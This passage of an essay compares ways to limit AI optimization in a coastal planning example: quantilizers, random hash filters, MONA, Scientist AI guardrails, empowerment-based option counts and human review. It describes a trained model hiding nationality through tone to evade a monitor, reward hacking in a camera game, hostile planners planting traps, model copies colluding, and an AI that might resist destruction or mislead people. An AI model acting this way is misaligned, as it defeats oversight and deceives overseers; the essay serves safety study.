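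Whether quantilizing is the right choice depends on what the score omits. *When to use quantilization* finds that it gives the best guarantee when hidden harms can be enormous but hidden benefits can't. If hidden harms have a known ceiling, taking the highest-scoring action may be better. If hidden effects can be enormous in both directions, only copying people exactly has a guarantee, because drawing from the top tenth might discard the plans whose hidden benefits made up for the harm in others. A list has the same problem. If the agency's score ignores the beach, a planner that chooses by score will tend to pass over the marsh whether it picks from a list or from a distribution.

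### Searching a random sample of all plans

Simon Fischer's random filter lets the AI search freely but accepts its answer only if the answer falls in a random subset of all possible outputs. In *how to safely use an optimizer*, people define the subset with a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a number. They pick the function at random and accept only answers whose number is zero. Nobody has to write out the subset, and anyone can check whether an answer belongs to it.

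Let $S$ be the number of satisfactory plans, $D$ the number of those that are dangerous, and $p$ the share of all plans that the filter keeps. Fischer's argument gives two bounds:

$$P(\text{some dangerous plan survives}) \le pD, \qquad P(\text{no satisfactory plan survives}) \le \frac{1}{pS}.$$

The filter works if some value of $p$ makes both small, which requires $D$ to be much smaller than $S$. If there are a trillion satisfactory plans and the filter keeps one plan in 100 billion, about ten satisfactory plans survive.

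| Dangerous share of satisfactory plans | Expected dangerous plans among the ten survivors |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |

The middle row has the same 1 per cent risk as a list of ten ordinary plans in the earlier example. The filter in effect produces a random list, although every plan on it already meets the required score. In the first row, the agency could loosen the filter a lot and still be safe. In the last row, no setting works, because a filter that keeps any satisfactory plans will probably keep a dangerous one too.

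Fischer expects dangerous plans to be extremely rare because a plan that secretly serves another goal, such as taking over the world, needs a great deal of optimization. Gwern illustrated the objection about omitted precautions with an AI that plans a large computing project to cure cancer. None of its plans includes changing the default password on a database, and outsiders copy the AI itself from the unprotected files.

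Both can be right about different dangers. Deliberate traps may be rare and careless omissions common. The filter would then guard against the traps, and people would have to find the omissions. Fischer also accepts that the method suits only goals for which most satisfactory plans avoid dangerous steps, such as releasing the AI.

The assumption is hard to test because people would need a random sample of satisfactory plans. Nearly all random text is nonsense, so they would need the untrusted optimizer to find the sample. Fischer suggests that people might estimate the number of dangerous outputs by asking for them under different filters and throwing the answers away, but a hostile AI could hold some back. Programmers could run a more modest test by writing many programs to one specification and counting the serious security holes. That would measure the rate among programs written by people,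 though, and the filter draws from all possible programs.

That last difference matters for the coast too, because the plans engineers would write are a tiny and unusual part of all the plans that reach a given score. Fischer shows how to favour more ordinary outputs by giving them more weight. The filter then approximates a quantilizer, but someone again has to specify which outputs are ordinary.

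### Does optimizing less cost too much?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) doubt that the benefits of weaker optimization justify the lost performance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they discuss quantilizers and satisficers (which take the first action that scores above a threshold). They expect a "significant performance cost" because these designs restrict planning everywhere.

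This objection applies partly to option lists, which also weaken the search, but people can use a list for some parts of a decision and a free search for others. Shah and colleagues also do not measure how much usefulness is lost, and they note that developers had not tested most of these methods in frontier systems. In the earlier calculation, a list kept between 15 and 75 per cent of the AI's benefit, depending on how good the human plans were, which is too wide a range for a single verdict.

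Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about training AI to minimize its largest possible regret, a rule that Savage proposed for people. The pure form would also have significant drawbacks, but they think researchers may be able to reduce these and keep the safety benefit. They are most hopeful about training AI to look only a short way ahead.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) changes how an AI learns from rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, so the AI can learn to set up a trick in one step and profit from it in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with a person's judgement. If $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$, $\gamma$ discounts future rewards and $A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, the two methods maximize

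$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_i + A_i.$$

An AI trained with MONA can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful. It gets no reward for a step whose only purpose is to make a later trick possible.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash decided on invented applications for $5,000 loans. It first summarized an application and then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary. A second model read each summary and reduced the reward for any mention of the applicant's nationality, which the decision was supposed to ignore. The researchers had rigged the data so that the correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and their nationality 100 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without nationality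 was

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

Across five training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit, while MONA roughly reached it. The second model almost never found a mention of nationality in either case. The ordinary AI had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary AI's performance fell sharply, but MONA's did not.

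In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the AI still used tone, so it was not using the hidden signal to avoid the checker. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the AI less likely to mention nationality openly.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced another of the original results in a simple grid game, where ordinary training teaches an agent to block a camera to collect a reward twice. These tasks are small and artificial, and the researchers designed them to encourage cheating. The results show that the method can work, but not how often it would help a planner with many more ways to cheat.

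MONA doesn't stop a trick that fits inside one step. Choosing a fifty-year coastal plan is one very large step, so people would have to divide the work into pieces small enough to judge. The AI also has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the trick returned when approval depended on results. When they had a fixed model make the loan decision from each summary and based approval on the outcome, the AI again learned to pass on nationality through tone. An agency that approved each step by running it through its coastal simulation could bring back the same problem.

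This approach limits the AI's benefit less than a list of human-written options does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the AI does at least as well as an expert, and can do better, if the approval correctly predicts how well that expert would do from each point onward. The AI can use ideas no person would have had, as long as a person can see their value beforehand. It would probably never learn "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant.

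MONA is most useful where lists are weak, in long series of choices and in carrying out a plan. In the example of the planner that puts off repairs to the sea wall for twenty years, an overseer who understands how walls decay would mark down the first postponement, without waiting for the wall to fail. MONA doesn't help if the overseer thinks each delay is sensible. Farquhar and colleagues also think it is sensible to restrict an agent to safe actions, but mainly in settings people understand thoroughly, because there are usually many ways to reach any result in the real world.

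### AI predicts and people choose

People can also make the decisions themselves and use AI only as a source of information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers are.

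In the coastal example, engineers would write the plans, the Scientist AI would estimate the flood damage under each one, and officials would decide. This is close to Robust Decision Making with a much better model. It keeps the improvement in prediction but loses some of the improvement in judgement, because people still have to weigh the predictions against each other, and nothing in the system overrules an official who wrongly rejects the best plan.

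A prediction can still influence what happens. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect on events. They also propose a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the world, so that the system has less opportunity to develop goals. Their paper is a research plan, and it remains an open question whether a very capable predictor would stay free of goals.

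Bengio and colleagues would also use the system as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high. How much this helps depends on how many plans the planner searches. In the earlier example, a million candidate plans included about a thousand bad ones, all scoring above every honest plan. A guardrail that caught 99 per cent of them would still let about ten through, and the planner would choose one of those. A list of ten ordinary plans has only a 1 per cent chance of containing a bad plan, and the same guardrail would reduce the chance of one getting through to about one in 10,000.

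### How many options should people see?

If AI proposes the options, somebody has to decide how many to show. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a number from an AI that aims to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal a person has.

More options let people reach more goals but also lead to more mistakes. Suppose each of $k$ options leads to a different outcome and a person wants one of them. In the model of imperfect choice that Heitzig and Potham use, the person picks the intended option with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where a higher $\beta$ means more reliable choices. The AI then chooses $k$ to maximize

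$$\log_2\!\left[k\left(\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}\right)^{\zeta}\right], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

The number $\zeta$ sets how strongly the AI prefers goals that people can reach reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With $\beta = 2$, the AI would show about six options. This matches the best list length in the earlier example only by coincidence, because bad plans limited the list there, whereas human error limits it here.

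With six options, this person would pick the one they meant only about 60 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable when choosing from a menu, but not when planning a sea wall. In the same paper, the AI would sometimes ask for confirmation, which partly remedies the problem. In one example, with a 10 per cent chance of error at each step and a small penalty for delay, it would ask once before obeying.

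The formula sets the number of options and leaves their content to the AI. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour if that increased its measure of their power. They also acknowledge that it would probably stop people from destroying it, although it would usually let them pause it. Because the measure will miss some aspects of power, they have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the top one. These results all come from very simple models.

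### Persuasion and tired reviewers against missing plans

The case for letting AI propose options is that people write poor lists of them. The Oklahoma students found only about a tenth of the good ideas for the parking problem and didn't realize how much they had missed. People can often recognize a good plan they would never have thought of. Relatedly, Shah and colleagues think that limiting AI to carrying out well-defined tasks for people gives up fairly little value, because curing diseases takes expertise more than autonomy.

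The case against having people review an AI's proposals is that they do it badly. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. An AI that writes proposals can also sway reviewers by choosing what to emphasize, while a planner that returns the number of an entry has almost no room to persuade anyone. Shah and colleagues warn that keeping people informed and in control adds to their mental workload, so adding more review doesn't always improve it.

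As a rough calculation, suppose that ten AI proposals are better than ten human plans by 1 on the earlier scale, that a bad plan loses 100, and that any bad plan the reviewers miss looks best and wins. Suppose also that one human plan in 1,000 is bad. If reviewers catch 14 per cent of bad plans from either source, the AI's proposals are worth using only if fewer than about one in 460 is bad. If reviewers catch 90 per cent, that threshold rises to about one in 90. Better review therefore makes AI proposals much more attractive, but a proposer that searches for high scores could easily exceed either threshold.

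The table compares the methods as they would apply to an agency's decision.

| Method | What it guarantees | What people have to do | Benefit it keeps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written list | Risk no greater than the sum of the entries' risks | Write and check detailed plans | Better judgement, but no new plans | Missing plans, vague entries, repeated choices |
| Quantilizer | Hidden cost at most $1/q$ times the ordinary level | Supply an accurate base distribution | Slightly more than a list with the same cap | Wrong base distribution, repeated choices |
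| Random filter | Probably no dangerous plan, if these are rare enough | Set the required score and the filter's size | New plans that are good enough | Common dangers, people loosening the filter |
| MONA | No reward for preparing later tricks | Judge each step in advance | New ideas whose value people can foresee | Tricks within a step, misled overseers |
| Scientist AI | Nothing yet, since nobody has shown that it stays free of goals | Write the options and choose | Better predictions | Wrong predictions, hidden goals |
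| AI proposes, people choose | Nothing beyond the quality of the review | Review the proposals and choose | New plans that people recognize as good | Persuasion, tired reviewers |

The written list still looks like the best starting point for the sea wall, because the agency has months to write it, engineers know the main kinds of plan, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the AI's motives. AI proposals are much more useful for a problem on which people have few good ideas, such as designing a vaccine, and people can review those proposals partly by testing them.

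### Combining the limits

The agency can use AI to find missing plans without letting it write the list. One model, which has never been given the score, suggests ideas, and engineers turn the ones they like into plans. A separate AI then chooses among those plans and returns only a number.

Rewriting protects the agency only if the engineers make the detailed decisions themselves. If they copy the AI's drawings and change only the wording, any trap in the drawings remains. It would be safer to show them only one sentence per idea, such as "let the river flood the old airfield first", and have them work out the route, the height and the limits on side effects.

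The two AIs should also be different models. Two copies of one model could share blind spots and, as Armstrong argued about oracles, might cooperate without exchanging messages. Using models from different developers reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, since the models may have learned from much of the same text.

Other limits can add protection that a list of human-written options lacks. Choosing between the top two plans by coin toss makes it harder for a hostile planner to be sure of getting the plan it wants. Developers could also use MONA to train the AI that carries out the work, a stage where the list gives little protection. These additions take time, so they are practical when planning a sea wall but not when a storm barrier must close tonight.

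A guardrail could let the agency use a longer list. If it independently caught 99 per cent of bad plans, a list of 1,000 would carry about the same 1 per cent risk as an unchecked list of ten, and the best ordinary plan would be worth 3.24 instead of 1.54. If it caught only 90 per cent, the risk from the long list would be nearly 10 per cent. Engineers can't write 1,000 detailed plans, so AI would have to write most of them, and those plans would have to be no more dangerous than the engineers' own. The guardrail would also need its own model of the coast, because if it used the agency's simulation, it would miss the flooding next door just as the planner does.
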